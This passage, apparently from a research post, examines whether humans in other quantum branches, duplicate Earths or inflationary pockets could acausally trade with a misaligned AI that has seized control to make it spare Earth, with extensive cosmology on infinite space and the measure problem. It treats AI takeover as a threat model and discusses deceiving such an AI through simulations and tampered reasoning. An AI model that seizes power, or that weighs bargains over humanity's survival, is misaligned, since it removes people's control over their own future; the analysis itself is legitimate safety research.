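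He also asked why Soares worked on AI safety at all. Quantum events determined that Soares was conceived rather than a less capable sibling. So if all the quantum events of the past 50 years together change the chance of success by no more than one part in 2^75, Soares's whole career cannot change it by more than that either, and he would do more good by buying malaria bed nets.

Greenblatt put numbers on this objection by supposing that Soares is 35 and that the chance of an AI takeover would be one in 10 billion higher without him. Greenblatt thought a smaller effect would be surprising and might suggest that Soares should do something else. A single even-odds quantum event 35 years ago could have decided whether Soares, or someone equally useful, was born. So one coincidence can shift the risk by one part in 10 billion, which is nearly four trillion times as much as one part in 2^75. Coincidences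 only ten years ago would have a smaller effect. Ten of them might change the weather or who catches a cold, and so give Soares one extra week of work in a 20-year career. That reduces the effect about a thousandfold, to one part in 10 trillion, which is still billions of times as much as one part in 2^75.

Greenblatt admitted that the argument was a bit messy. His figure of one in 10 billion averages over different ways the fixed facts might be, but the trade depends on the share of branches that succeed given the actual facts. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humanity's fate could go either way and a 99% chance that it is settled. Safety work could be well worth doing because of the 1%, even though it would make practically no difference in the other 99%. An AI that had won would probably be in a world that was settled against humans, where branches in which humans survive might be as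 rare as Soares supposes. Matolcsi foresaw that Soares might offer a related defence, that his choices are tied to those of people in worlds that really could go either way. Matolcsi answered that, in that case, he could not see why people here should be unable to bargain with them.

Soares's own answer was that how firmly the result is fixed doesn't affect whether you should act. If you lived in a completely deterministic universe and did not know whether it would survive, you would not give up just because the answer was already settled, since your actions help settle it. This is a good reason to keep working on safety in a deterministic world. It does not address the narrower point about conception, because if who you are depends on quantum chance, then so does whatever your work achieves.

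When Matolcsi pressed him on this, Soares's answer depended on the starting date. Asking whether 75 well-chosen quantum events could save a doomed world amounts to asking whether the surviving share is at least one in 2^75. If the count starts once people can hear self-replicating factories coming towards them, he thought 75 events would very likely not be enough. If it starts now, his best guess was that it would take more than 75, but he had not thought about it much and said he might be lacking imagination. If it starts 50 years ago, he answered "Very likely!" to whether 75 would be enough, because that many events allow a great many different populations.

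That settles most of the dispute about the number 75 in Matolcsi's favour, as long as branches from decades ago can count as payers, but it doesn't settle whether the trade would work. If only one branch in 10 billion succeeds, the survivors can still buy a star system for about one part in four trillion of their resources, but making up for a year's delay would take more than twice everything they own. Greenblatt agreed that a share of successful branches this small is "rough from a trade perspective".

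Matolcsi suggested ways to keep the AI from relying on its own estimate of the share. The survivors could run some simulations in which the humans are less organized and less prepared than we are. An AI that thought its makers hopeless would then have to consider that it might be in such a simulation, run by more competent humans. The survivors could even interfere with a simulated AI's thinking so that it underestimated humanity's chances, though Matolcsi was unsure this would be ethical. One commenter replied that these tricks matter only to AIs with a poor grasp of decision theory.

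### Four questions for any substitute

If quantum branches do not exist, or all end the same way, a substitute has to provide what they would have provided. These four questions apply to each candidate.

1. Does it exist? Whether other branches do depends on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. A copy of Earth in a distant part of space depends on the size and contents of the universe, which is a separate question.
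2. Do its outcomes vary? If alignment is too hard for people like us, copies of us will fail for the same reason wherever they live. A useful substitute has to contain some civilizations that succeed, either by luck or because they differ from us in some way that matters.
3. Would it pay? Someone in a branch that split off last year may have lost the same friends and family that we would lose here. Aliens have never heard of us, and would need some other motive.
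4. Would the payment count for the AI? An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, anywhere at all, gains from paperclips in another branch. An AI that cares only about the part of the universe it can reach gains nothing from them, however many planets the survivors hand over.

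## Duplicate Earths in an infinite universe

If many-worlds is false, there is no other branch where humans kept control of their AI. But if space is infinite and filled with galaxies like ours, there should be another planet very far away with the same continents, wars and people, where the AI did not take over. A duplicate Earth is a distant region of our own space whose history matches ours to some stated degree of detail.

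The physicists Garriga and Vilenkin point out in *Many worlds in one* that their argument for duplicate Earths holds on any interpretation of quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, each branch would contain infinitely many of them.

### Why history would repeat

If infinitely many card dealers each shuffle a pack of 52 cards well, every order turns up infinitely often, because there are only about 8 × 10^67 possible orders. The argument for duplicate Earths has the same form. An infinite space contains infinitely many regions the size of ours, and if matter has the same statistics everywhere, each region is like a fresh shuffle. A region of finite size has only finitely many distinguishable histories, so the histories have to repeat.

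Infinitely many packs of cards need not include every possible order. If every dealer opened a new pack and didn't shuffle it, all the packs would be in the same order. Even with fair shuffling, some order could in principle never appear, but *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* notes that the probability of this is exactly zero.

The hardest claim to defend is that the number of histories is finite. Garriga and Vilenkin divide the part of spacetime we can see into small cells, and the possible values of each physical quantity into bins. Quantum mechanics limits how fine these divisions can be, because histories that differ too slightly interfere with each other and no longer have separate probabilities. The universe is about 10^61 Planck times old (a Planck time is about 10^-44 seconds), which gives about 10^244 cells of the smallest size they consider, across three dimensions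 of space and one of time. The number of histories is then at most about e^(10^244). With atom-sized cells, which they think more realistic, the exponent falls below 10^150.

They call this far from a rigorous proof. They have to put all matter above a certain enormous density, such as may exist inside black holes, into a single bin. *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space* (2013) lists the division of space into finitely many cells as a separate assumption, and no experiment has shown that space is divided into cells.

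This gap matters little for trade, because a trading partner only has to be similar to us. If physical quantities vary continuously, no two regions match perfectly, but some will match as closely as you like, just as no two people are exactly the same height but many are the same height to the nearest millimetre. Ellis and Brundrit argued in 1979 that an infinite, roughly uniform universe would contain regions with histories very similar to ours.

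There is good evidence that matter is spread uniformly on large scales, as far as telescopes can see. Tegmark's *Parallel Universes* (2003) describes a test that places a large sphere at random locations and compares how much mass it encloses each time. For spheres about 30 million light-years in radius, the mass varies by about as much as its average. The variation falls to about 1% at a billion light-years and about one part in 100,000 at the scale of the observable universe. It would be odd if galaxies stopped just beyond the edge of the observable universe, though we can't observe that region to check.

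A deeper worry is that infinitely many regions might not all be independent. Aguirre and Tegmark (2010), in *Born in an Infinite Universe*, mention arguments that a universe with a permanent positive cosmological constant, the simplest explanation for our universe's accelerating expansion, can vary in only finitely many independent ways. They regard it as an open question how this fits with infinite space. If those arguments are right, counting each region as an independent random sample could be a mistake even if space is infinite.

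### How far away the nearest copy is

Tegmark estimates that the nearest region identical to our whole observable universe is about 10^(10^115) metres away. At temperatures below 100 million degrees, a region of that size has room for about 10^115 protons. He treats each place as either full or empty, which gives 2^(10^115) possible arrangements, so you would have to search about that many regions to find a repeat of ours. Volume grows as the cube of distance, so the distance is roughly the cube root of that number, or about 10^(10^114) metres before Tegmark's rounding. The numbers are so large that the result is effectively the same whether the unit is a metre or the radius of the observable universe.

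Smaller regions should have closer duplicates. Tegmark estimates that the nearest sphere identical to the one within 100 light-years of us is about 10^(10^91) metres away. People at its centre would have the same experiences as us for the next century, since nothing from outside could reach them sooner. He estimates that the nearest copy of you is about 10^(10^29) metres away, but thinks it is probably much closer, because his estimates treat matter as arranged at random. Planets form and life evolves by processes that work everywhere, and there are probably at least 10^20 habitable planets in the observable universe alone.

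For trade, we can ask how much of our history has to match. If B independent yes-or-no questions, each with even odds, specify the match, we would have to search about 2^B planets to find a matching one. Ten more questions multiply the number of planets by about a thousand and the distance by about ten. The table starts from Tegmark's 10^20 habitable planets, and the last two rows use his slots, where the starting number makes no difference.

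| What has to match | Questions (B) | Distance to the nearest match, in radii of the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Facts true of one habitable planet in 10^20 | 66 | About 1 |
| A hundred even-odds facts | 100 | About 2,300 |
| Every word of ten million books | 10^14 | 1 followed by 10 trillion zeros |
| One human body, particle by particle | 10^29 | 1 followed by 10^28 zeros |
| The whole observable universe | 10^115 | 1 followed by 10^114 zeros |

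The figure for the books assumes a million characters each, at eight bits a character. This is too high, because much of what people write is predictable, but it gives an idea of what "the same recorded history" might require. A planet with that same history is extremely far away, but the distance to it has one quadrillionth as many zeros as the distance to an exact copy of one reader.

Acausal trade requires only predictions, so neither party has to travel, and distance doesn't make the trade harder. Space only has to be large enough to contain the other party. Garriga and Vilenkin expected that people might one day visit regions that are now separate and compare histories, but Tegmark notes that these regions will stay out of reach forever if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating.

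### Is space infinite?

Astronomers look for the curvature of space in the cosmic microwave background, light that has travelled to us since about 400,000 years after the Big Bang. This light has hot and cold spots whose true size physicists can calculate. The spots look larger than they would in flat space if space is closed (curved like the surface of a ball), and smaller if it is open (curved like a saddle). The curvature parameter Ω_K is zero for flat space, negative for closed space and positive for open space. Closed space is finite, while flat and open spaces are infinite in their simplest forms.

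The spots alone leave some ambiguity, because a different expansion history can make them look the same size. Astronomers therefore also use as a ruler the preferred distance between galaxies that sound waves in the early universe left behind. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona has made the recent measurements of this distance.

The table's values for the Planck satellite are quoted from Wu (2026), *The open-Universe signal*. The value that includes the Atacama Cosmology Telescope (ACT) in Chile is from *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025). The values for DESI's newer data are from *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026), and the value that adds ground-based microwave telescopes to DESI is from *Inflation, Open Universes, and Dark Energy* (2026).

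| Data | Ω_K |
|---|---|
| Planck microwave spots alone, 2018 analysis | −0.044 (+0.018, −0.015) |
| Planck, later analysis | −0.012 ± 0.010 |
| Planck with older galaxy surveys | 0.0007 ± 0.0019 |
| Planck, ACT and DESI | 0.0019 ± 0.0015 |
| Microwave background and DESI's newer galaxy spacings | 0.0023 ± 0.0011 |
| The same, with more detail on how DESI's galaxies cluster | 0.0028 ± 0.0011 |
| DESI with ground-based microwave telescopes added | 0.0030 ± 0.0011 |
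| Microwave background and DESI, if dark energy can change over time | 0.0001 (+0.0015, −0.0017) |

Planck's early result pointed to a closed universe, and *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) calls it the historical outlier. More recent results hint at a slightly open universe. The curvature value of 0.0028 is about 2.4 standard errors from zero, and if space were flat, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 60 tries. The gap falls below two standard errors with a different treatment of the Planck data, and it disappears if dark energy, whatever is speeding up the universe's expansion, can change over time.

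Wu reached a similar conclusion without the microwave background. Galaxy spacings, supernovae and other measurements of the later universe gave a curvature parameter of 0.049 ± 0.037 under the standard model of cosmology. When Wu added one new ingredient to the model, such as dark energy that changes over time, the result was close to flat, and the flat versions fitted better than the curved ones. Wu therefore thinks the open signal comes from the standard model being too rigid, but concedes that the evidence is not decisive. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) tries to avoid that rigidity by not assuming a particular formula for the expansion, and its three main combinations of data still lean towards an open universe. The duplicates argument would work just as well in an open universe as in a flat one.

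### Why a flat result cannot prove that space is infinite

A curvature measurement consistent with zero will always allow a slightly closed space, which would be finite but huge, however precise the measurement becomes. Precision is also limited because we see only one region of space, and if it contains slightly more or less matter than average, the difference looks like a slight curvature. Waterhouse and Zibin (2008), in *The cosmic variance of Omega*, calculated that no observation can measure the curvature parameter Ω_K to better than about 0.000015. Leonard, Bull and Allison (2016), in *Spatial curvature endgame*, put the practical limit near 0.0001 and forecast that the coming generation of surveys would be ten times less precise than that unless astronomers make strong assumptions about dark energy.

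*How flat can you get?* (2009) used the data available at the time to estimate the probability that space is infinite. The estimates ranged from 67% to 98%, depending on the prior assumptions. They count every flat or open space as infinite, but such spaces can be finite.

Space could be flat and finite without having an edge, like the world of a video game in which a character who walks off the right side of the screen reappears on the left. In such a universe, a traveller who went far enough in one direction would come home. Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Topology of the Universe*, call it a long-standing misconception that measuring curvature can settle whether space is infinite. Einstein's equations describe how space curves from place to place but barely constrain how it joins up. Flat space can join up in 18 different ways, counting the ordinary infinite one, and negatively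 curved space can be finite too.

If space joined up with itself on a small enough scale, microwave light from the same distant places would reach us from two directions, and astronomers would see two circles on the sky with the same pattern of hot and cold spots. They have found no such circles in the maps from Planck and an earlier satellite. Petersen, Akrami and colleagues (2022) explain in *Cosmic topology. Part I. Limits on orientable Euclidean manifolds from circle searches* that the shortest loop through our position must therefore be longer than 98.5% of the width of the region that the microwave light comes from. But in most of the flat spaces they studied, loops through other places can be two to six times shorter than that width, or shorter still. In 2003 Tegmark counted the failure to find joined-up space as support for infinite space. Copi and colleagues, with two more decades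 of data, think the searches have excluded only some of the possibilities.

Space that wraps around on itself would also create false duplicates in the sky. Light that had travelled all the way around would show us distant images of our own galaxy, which cosmologists call clones. The people in those images would be our own ancestors, who could not trade for our survival because they belong to the same history as we do.

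### How far the measurements fall short

If space is closed, limits from ACT and DESI imply that its radius of curvature is more than 343 billion light-years, at 95% confidence. A simple closed space with that radius would have about 1,900 times the volume of the observable universe. At Tegmark's rate of 10^20 habitable planets per observable universe, it would contain about 2 × 10^23 of them, enough to find a match on 77 yes-or-no questions.

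If space is flat but connects back on itself, the guarantee is weaker. A cube whose opposite faces connect, with sides just long enough to escape the search for circles, would have less than twice the volume of the observable universe, enough for 67 questions. Better measurements would not help much. Even if astronomers reached the precision that Waterhouse and Zibin think is the best possible, and ruled out any closed space with a curvature above that limit, the smallest closed space still allowed would have about two million times the volume of the observable universe, enough for 88 questions.

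The library of ten million books needed about 10^14 questions, a trillion times as many. So observation can't establish that there are duplicate Earths in any interesting sense. Anyone who believes in them relies on the simplest model of cosmology, in which space is infinite, or on theories of inflation (rapid expansion in the early universe), many of which predict infinite space.

Space only has to be large enough to contain the match, not infinite. An AI that is unsure can discount the payment, as it would for many-worlds. If it gives many-worlds a 15% chance and a space large and varied enough for duplicates a 67% chance, and treats these as independent, the chance that at least one is true is about 72%. The survivors would then have to offer about 1.4 times the basic payment, instead of the nearly seven times needed with many-worlds alone.

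### Copies turn out as branches would

Suppose humanity keeps control of AI only if the photon passes through the half-silvered mirror. Passing through has a weight of 0.36, and bouncing off has a weight of 0.64. In an infinite space, infinitely many duplicate Earths have reached this moment with the same mirror. Aguirre and Tegmark argue that the photon passes through on 36% of them.

Aguirre and Tegmark start with a finite number of copies, N. Before anyone looks, quantum mechanics describes all the mirrors together as a combination of 2^N terms, one for each possible list of results. For three mirrors there are eight terms, and the one in which all three photons pass has a weight of 0.36 × 0.36 × 0.36, or about 0.047. They show that the total weight of the terms in which the share of photons that pass differs from 36% by more than some small amount ε is at most 2 × e^(−2ε²N). For an error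 of five percentage points, this is about 1% with 1,000 copies and less than one part in 10^21 with 10,000 copies. With infinitely many copies it is zero, so every term that still has any weight describes a universe where 36% of the photons passed.

This works whichever interpretation of quantum mechanics is right. If measurement picks out a single term, as on the Copenhagen view, that term contains infinitely many Earths where the photon passed and infinitely many where it bounced, in the right proportion. If no term ever disappears, every term contains the same mixture. Pilot-wave theory gives the same answer if the particles' starting positions vary from region to region as the theory assumes.

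The result doesn't require an infinite universe. Aguirre and Tegmark calculate that with 10^1000 copies, a modest number in many theories of inflation, the usual quantum probabilities would be correct to 100 decimal places except in a part of the wavefunction with a weight of about 10^(−10^800).

Aguirre and Tegmark also claim that the dispute over whether the wavefunction collapses no longer matters, and that the many worlds of quantum mechanics are one world described many times. *The Level I Multiverse is not the same as the Level III* (2017) accepts that their model would account for quantum uncertainty, but denies that the copies in space and the branches are the same thing. Aguirre and Tegmark admit to a chicken-and-egg problem, since they use infinite space to explain quantum probability, while some theories use quantum events to explain infinite space. The trade with AI depends only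 on how often each outcome occurs. If humans on 36% of the Earths like ours keep control of their AI, those humans can carry out their side of the trade, whatever one thinks about branches.

Copies are simpler to trade with than branches in one respect. Using branches requires accepting that a branch's weight matters and the number of branches does not. With copies, the success share is an ordinary frequency, which one could find by counting the Earths inside a large enough sphere and how many of them survived.

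### The same share of winners

Because the copies match the branches, relying on duplicate Earths has the same main weakness as relying on branches. The difficulty of alignment, like a digit of pi, is the same everywhere. If it is so hard that humans succeed in one branch in a trillion, then one in a trillion duplicate Earths with histories like ours will succeed, and each will have to divide what it can offer among about a trillion that fail. A larger space adds successes and failures in the same proportion, so the survivors can offer no more for each failed Earth than they could across branches.

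The same holds for Soares's 75 coincidences. If only one duplicate in 2^75 wins, the nearest winner is about 33 million times as far away as the nearest duplicate. An infinite universe still contains infinitely many winners, so each loser could even be matched with a different winner, at greater and greater distances. But this does not create any more paperclips. Any sufficiently large part of space still has only one winner for every 2^75 losers, so the paperclips the winners make fall short of those the losers give up, unless an AI values them in a way that ignores how densely they are spread.

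If many-worlds and infinite space are both true, the AI should not add the payment from duplicate Earths to the payment from other branches as if the duplicates were a second chance. An AI that thinks alignment succeeds in one in a trillion branches has no reason to expect a higher success rate among duplicate Earths.

Duplicate Earths can replace Everett branches if many-worlds is false. They don't help if alignment failure is quantum-robust, meaning that alignment fails in nearly all branches that split off after a given date, because it would then also fail on nearly every Earth with the same history up to that date.

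### Loose matches and early branches

The date also matters for copies, as the point up to which their history must match ours. Garriga and Vilenkin consider all the civilizations whose history is identical to ours up to the present. Together, their futures take every possible course, as the futures of branches that split today would. If the histories have to match only up to 1976, the copies correspond to branches that split off 50 years ago, and other people run the AI companies on many of them.

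Earths can also be loosely matched without specifying when they diverged. Suppose two Earths have the same newspapers, books and public events, but a rival government has a secret AI laboratory on ours and not on the other. A branch that splits from ours today will have the laboratory, because it was built years ago. A branch without it must have split before the decision to build it. Matching Earths only by their public records therefore allows the same kinds of difference as an earlier split, and a less detailed description corresponds to a still earlier one.

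This can raise the share of Earths that succeed, as Soares expected for branches that split off decades ago. Suppose that Earths identical to ours today succeed one time in 2^80, and Earths that match ours only up to 1976 succeed one time in 10 billion. Winners in the first group could not buy even one star system for each loser, but winners in the second group easily could, and the Earths they save would include those in the first group. The AI here would have to expect payment from people who share our history only up to 1976 and have since had different colleagues, leaders and perhaps wars.

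Looser matching improves the odds of success, but it gives the winners less reason to care about us in particular, and so a weaker motive to help us. A winner whose history matches ours up to 1976 may share grandparents with us, while one whose history matches only up to the Stone Age shares little more than our species. Soares objects that strangers in early branches have a vast number of other failed worlds to spend resources on, and this objection applies equally to loosely matched copies.

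Accepting a rougher resemblance also reduces how much space the argument needs. Matching every word in the library took 10^14 yes-or-no questions, and a rougher match would take far fewer. But a closed space at the limit of the ACT measurements has room for only 77 questions, too few to match even 40 letters of a DNA sequence by chance. A planet that resembles ours so slightly might have oceans, cities and computers, but aliens would control its AI.

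## Inflationary multiverses

Belief in duplicate Earths often rests on cosmic inflation, the theory that space expanded extremely fast before the hot, dense state usually called the Big Bang. In most versions, inflation always continues somewhere and keeps producing new regions at least as large as everything we can see. Some physicists think the constants of nature differ between these regions. A misaligned AI would then have a wider range of possible trading partners, but the fraction of civilizations that succeed would be much harder to estimate.

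### How inflation works

Inflation requires a form of energy that does not thin out as space expands. In Einstein's theory, such energy makes gravity repel, so space doubles repeatedly at regular intervals. Physicists call this state a false vacuum because it resembles empty space but is unstable. When it decays, its energy turns into a hot gas of particles, and anyone who later evolves there would call that moment the Big Bang. Cosmologists attribute the energy to a field called the inflaton. They measure inflation in e-folds, each of which stretches distances by a factor of e, or about 2.7. About 60 e-folds, which stretch distances by a factor of 10^26, would account for the universe we observe.

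Guth's 2006 talk *Eternal inflation and its implications* sets out the evidence for inflation, which he proposed in 1981. The microwave background has the same temperature in every direction to one part in 100,000. Without inflation, the regions it comes from could have reached the same temperature only if signals had travelled at 100 times the speed of light. Inflation solves this because those regions were close enough to reach the same temperature before space stretched. It also explains why space is nearly flat. One second after the Big Bang, the density of matter must have matched the value for flat space to one part in 10^15, and inflation pushes the density towards exactly that value. Finally, inflation would magnify quantum fluctuations into a particular pattern of hot and cold spots in the microwave background, which telescopes have found.

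The simplest models of inflation fitted the data in 2006, according to Guth, but no longer do. They predict gravitational waves that astronomers have failed to find, and *Breaking Eternal Inflation* (Piccirilli, León and colleagues, 2025) counts them as ruled out under the standard treatment. Models in which the inflaton's energy forms a long, nearly level plateau still fit, though some theorists find them contrived. Inflation remains the dominant theory of the early universe, even according to *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026), which lists its problems at length.

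### Why it does not end everywhere

In a simple example from Guth, a stretch of false vacuum triples in length during each time interval while a third of it decays, so the length still inflating doubles every interval. Any particular spot will almost certainly stop inflating eventually, but the total length of false vacuum keeps growing. Each part that decays becomes what Guth calls a pocket universe, a region where inflation has ended inside a larger space where it continues.

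Inflation can also go on forever when the inflaton is rolling down a slope, which physicists call slow-roll eternal inflation. Each time space expands by one e-fold, its volume grows about 20 times, so one region becomes about 20. Quantum fluctuations push the field a little up or down the slope in each region. If the field has a better than one in 20 chance of ending up higher than before, the number of regions still inflating keeps growing. In false-vacuum eternal inflation, the field is instead stuck in a dip, and pockets form as bubbles when it escapes by quantum tunnelling. Guth thinks essentially all models of inflation are eternal.

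This argument is theoretical, since nobody has observed another pocket universe. *Making predictions in the multiverse* (Freivogel 2011) gives three conditions for concluding that our region came from eternal inflation. At least one false vacuum must decay more slowly than it expands. The universe must have had some chance of starting in such a state. And we must be equally likely to be anywhere that fits what we observe, so that the infinitely many places produced by eternal inflation outweigh any finite number of others. Someone who rejects the last assumption can accept that eternal inflation is possible and still doubt that it happened here.

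### Why a pocket can look infinite from inside

Suppose workers extend a road by a mile every day, forever, and each village along it counts its years from the day the road arrived. On any given date the road has reached a finite number of villages, but infinitely many villages will eventually have a year ten.

A pocket universe grows in a similar way, because the false vacuum around it keeps decaying. Measured by a global time that covers all of space, the pocket may be finite at every moment. People inside it measure time from the end of inflation at their location, and relativity allows them to treat all places with the same local age as simultaneous. Together, those places form an infinite space. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* explains that the entire universe may therefore be finite at a given global time while every pocket in it is infinite on the inside. Nobody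 can travel out of a pocket into the false vacuum, because that would mean going back in time.

So one pocket is enough for the argument about duplicate Earths.

### Constants that differ from pocket to pocket

String theory, a proposed theory of all particles and forces, requires more dimensions of space than the three we see. In the version Freivogel describes, the world has 11 dimensions including time, and seven are too small to notice. These small dimensions can take perhaps 10^1000 stable or nearly stable shapes, by an estimate Guth quotes, and their shape affects the masses of particles and the strengths of forces. Physicists call the set of possible shapes the landscape. Eternal inflation could produce all of these shapes, since the small dimensions in each new bubble may have a different shape from those in the space around it.

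Freivogel's best evidence for the landscape is a prediction about the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space. Simple estimates of it are 123 orders of magnitude too large. Steven Weinberg argued in the 1980s that galaxies, and so people, could form only where the constant is very small. If it varies from place to place, observers should find a value small enough for galaxies but probably not zero. Astronomers found such a value in 1998. Guth treats such explanations as a last resort, and many physicists dislike them because they give up on deriving the constants from a theory. Weinberg's success is also a single case, and nobody has measured a constant in another pocket.

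None of these physicists discusses AI, so what follows about trade is an inference from their work. If our own pocket is infinite, it already contains every history that our physics allows, including every kind of alien that could evolve under our constants, so other pockets add only civilizations that could not exist here. In some, stars might burn for longer and species might have more time to evolve. In others, fast electronics might be hard to build, giving people 500 years rather than 50 to study AI before anyone could make a dangerous one.

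Extra time would help if alignment is just a long research project, but not if the obstacle lies in mathematics or computer science. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running. That proof doesn't depend on the mass of the electron, so it holds in every pocket. Turing's result does not make alignment impossible, because people can choose to build only programs that they know how to check. But if a similar theorem meant that no civilization could check the goals of an AI cleverer than itself, it would hold whatever the constants were, and every civilization would need to avoid building such an AI or get lucky.

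Different physics can also prevent people from delivering their side of a trade. For example, people in a pocket universe without stable iron could not make steel paperclips.

### Evidence that would rule it out

Measuring the curvature of space can test whether there was a long period of inflation. Such a period flattens whatever curvature space began with, but it also leaves ripples, some longer than the distance we can see. Part of a very long ripple looks to us like a slight curvature. The same ripples would make opposite parts of the sky slightly warmer or cooler in the microwave background. Those temperature differences are only about one part in 100,000, so the ripples cannot produce much curvature. In *Spatial Curvature Falsifies Eternal Inflation*, Kleban and Schillo (2012) calculate that a curvature parameter Ω_K more than about 0.0001 from zero would be very unlikely after a long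 period of inflation. The inside of a bubble is an exception, because bubbles start out open.

| Measured Ω_K | Slow-roll eternal inflation in our past | A bubble from a false vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.0001 (space is closed) | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Between −0.0001 and 0.0001 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Above 0.0001 (space is open) | Ruled out | Allowed |

Clear evidence that space is closed would therefore count against both kinds. Early Planck data hinted at a closed universe, but the hint did not hold up. A more recent hint of an open universe, still uncertain, points towards a bubble. Curvature near zero would not test eternal inflation, because inflation that ended everywhere would also make space flat.

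Kleban and Schillo admit that a bubble might form in some unknown way that leaves it closed, and that a full understanding of eternal inflation might require a new interpretation of quantum mechanics. Their test also concerns the inflation that produced our own region. They still argue that a closed universe would be hard to reconcile with any theory that allows eternal inflation, because such theories lead us to expect a great deal of inflation in our past.

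### Physicists who reject it

Some physicists accept inflation but deny that it must be eternal. Piccirilli and colleagues argue that the usual reasoning confuses quantum uncertainty with random jumps. They say a field with an uncertain value has not jumped until something like a measurement picks out one value, and the early universe contained nobody to measure it. *Addressing the so called quantum/classical "divide" in gravitational contexts* (2025) concludes on similar grounds that there is currently no solid argument for eternal inflation.

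But without real jumps, perfectly smooth space would stay smooth and galaxies would never form, so Piccirilli and colleagues assume that the wavefunction collapses spontaneously. León (2017), in *Eternal inflation and the quantum birth of cosmic structure*, had already argued that collapse could bring inflation to an end everywhere. However, real jumps might also push the inflaton back up its slope and make inflation eternal. The 2025 model avoids this by weakening the collapse for very long ripples, which matter most for eternal inflation, while leaving the ripples that became galaxies almost unchanged. It fits the Planck data about as well as the standard model does. The fit shows that such a theory is possible, but this is a modest achievement because the model has two extra adjustable parameters, chosen partly to prevent eternal inflation.

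This would be awkward for trade because spontaneous collapse, one way many-worlds could be false, would in this version remove the other pockets along with the other branches. Space might still be infinite for some other reason.

Other critics agree that inflation leads to a multiverse and reject inflation for that reason. *Anti-Ultralocality and Plateau Models of Inflation* (2026) describes computer simulations of the plateau models that still fit the data. In one, the field at every point in the simulated space starts out rolling away from the part of the plateau where inflation would be eternal, yet the whole space enters the eternal regime well before 60 e-folds. The paper counts this as a failure because a theory of inflation should explain why the universe came out smooth, and a multiverse also contains regions that came out every other way. According to Guth, Paul Steinhardt discovered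 that this kind of inflation is eternal. *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011) gives him as its example of people who think the trouble with probabilities in a multiverse casts serious doubt on inflation itself.

### The measure problem

That problem also affects the bargain with a misaligned AI, which depends on p, the share of civilizations that keep control of their AI. If infinitely many keep control and infinitely many lose it, p is infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined.

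Guth illustrates the problem with whole numbers, where the fraction that are odd depends on the order in which you count them. If you count 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half are odd. If you always take two odd numbers and then an even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on), you still reach every number exactly once, but about two-thirds of those counted so far are odd.

Inside one pocket, counting within a growing sphere gives a natural order, and the share converges to the same value wherever the sphere is centred. Pockets themselves have no such order, because no signal can pass between them and observers disagree about which formed earlier. A measure is a rule that provides an order, usually by cutting off the infinite space, counting what is inside the cutoff, and moving the cutoff further and further out.

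The obvious rule is to start a large number of clocks together, let them drift apart as space expands, and count everything that happens before they show some time T. Suppose new volume appears at a rate proportional to e^(3Ht), where H is the rate of expansion. A civilization that needs a time A after its local Big Bang to reach some stage is counted only if its region formed before T − A, and the volume that formed by then is proportional to e^(3H(T − A)). For a civilization that is older by D, the volume is proportional to e^(3H(T − A − D)). The younger kind is more common by a factor of

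e^(3HD).

If the volume doubles every year, civilizations of a given age outnumber those 30 years older by about a billion to one. This ratio does not depend on the cutoff time T.

Actual inflation would be far faster. Guth estimates that the number of pockets grows by a factor of e^(10^37) every second. He concludes that, under this rule, there is almost certainly no civilization in the visible universe even one second more advanced than ours, since the universe would have to be one second older to contain it. He calls this result the youngness paradox and takes it as a sign that the rule is wrong.

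### What the rule would do to payers

No source applies the paradox to trade with AI, but the step is short. A misaligned AI has to decide whether to spare people soon after it takes over. Payers have to win, settle other planets, and then build whatever the AI wants, so they are older when they pay than the AI is when it decides. Let p be the success share among civilizations of the same age. If payers are older by D, the payment condition becomes

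p × f × e^(−3HD) > (1 − p) × c.

If one world in ten succeeds, sparing humans takes only one star system, and the payers hand over everything they own (f = 1), the condition holds only when 3HD is below about 50. They would then have to hand everything over within 72 years if the volume doubled every year, or within about 5 × 10^−36 seconds at Guth's rate.

An AI that reasons this way should also discount the paperclips it would make long after taking over, which would be most of them. This makes the bargain worse, because Earth's matter is the first that the AI could use. Sparing the planet would mean giving up its earliest paperclips, which this rule weights most heavily, in return for paperclips that somebody else makes later.

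This rule can't be right if it is meant to predict what we see. *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure* (De Simone, Guth and colleagues, 2008) calculates that observers who evolved a billion years faster than us would outnumber us by a factor of about e^(10^60). They would see a microwave background at 2.9 degrees above absolute zero, but we see it at 2.73. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (Bousso, Freivogel and Yang, 2007) looks for a modified version of the rule that would fit our observations and finds none.

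### Rules that leave payers alone

De Simone and colleagues measure time by how much space has expanded. Under this scale-factor rule, very fast inflation no longer gives younger regions a huge advantage, because faster expansion also makes the clock run faster. Observers like us are then about 0.8 times as common as those who evolved a billion years faster. By the same formula, payers a thousand years older than the AI would be less common by about one part in five million. Payers ten billion years older would still be about 15% as common, and could make up for the loss by paying six or seven times as much.

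Another approach compares how often each kind of pocket forms and uses growing spheres inside each one. Under it, a payer's age makes no difference. In *What can the observation of nonzero curvature tell us?*, Guth and Nomura (2012) group measures by whether they give extra weight to regions that expanded more. The clock rule gives extra weight to all expansion, the pocket-by-pocket rule only to the ordinary inflation after a pocket forms, and the scale-factor rule to none. Guth and Nomura say that if future measurements confirm that space is open, the right rule must be one that gives no extra weight to expansion.

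| Rule | A payer a billion years older than the AI | Known problem |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all clocks at the same time | Rarer by a factor of about e^(10^60) | Predicts a much younger universe than ours |
| Stop after the same amount of expansion | About 0.8 times as common | Depends on how one treats regions that have collapsed into galaxies |
| Compare pockets, with spheres inside each | Equally common | Strongly favours extreme differences in density between places |

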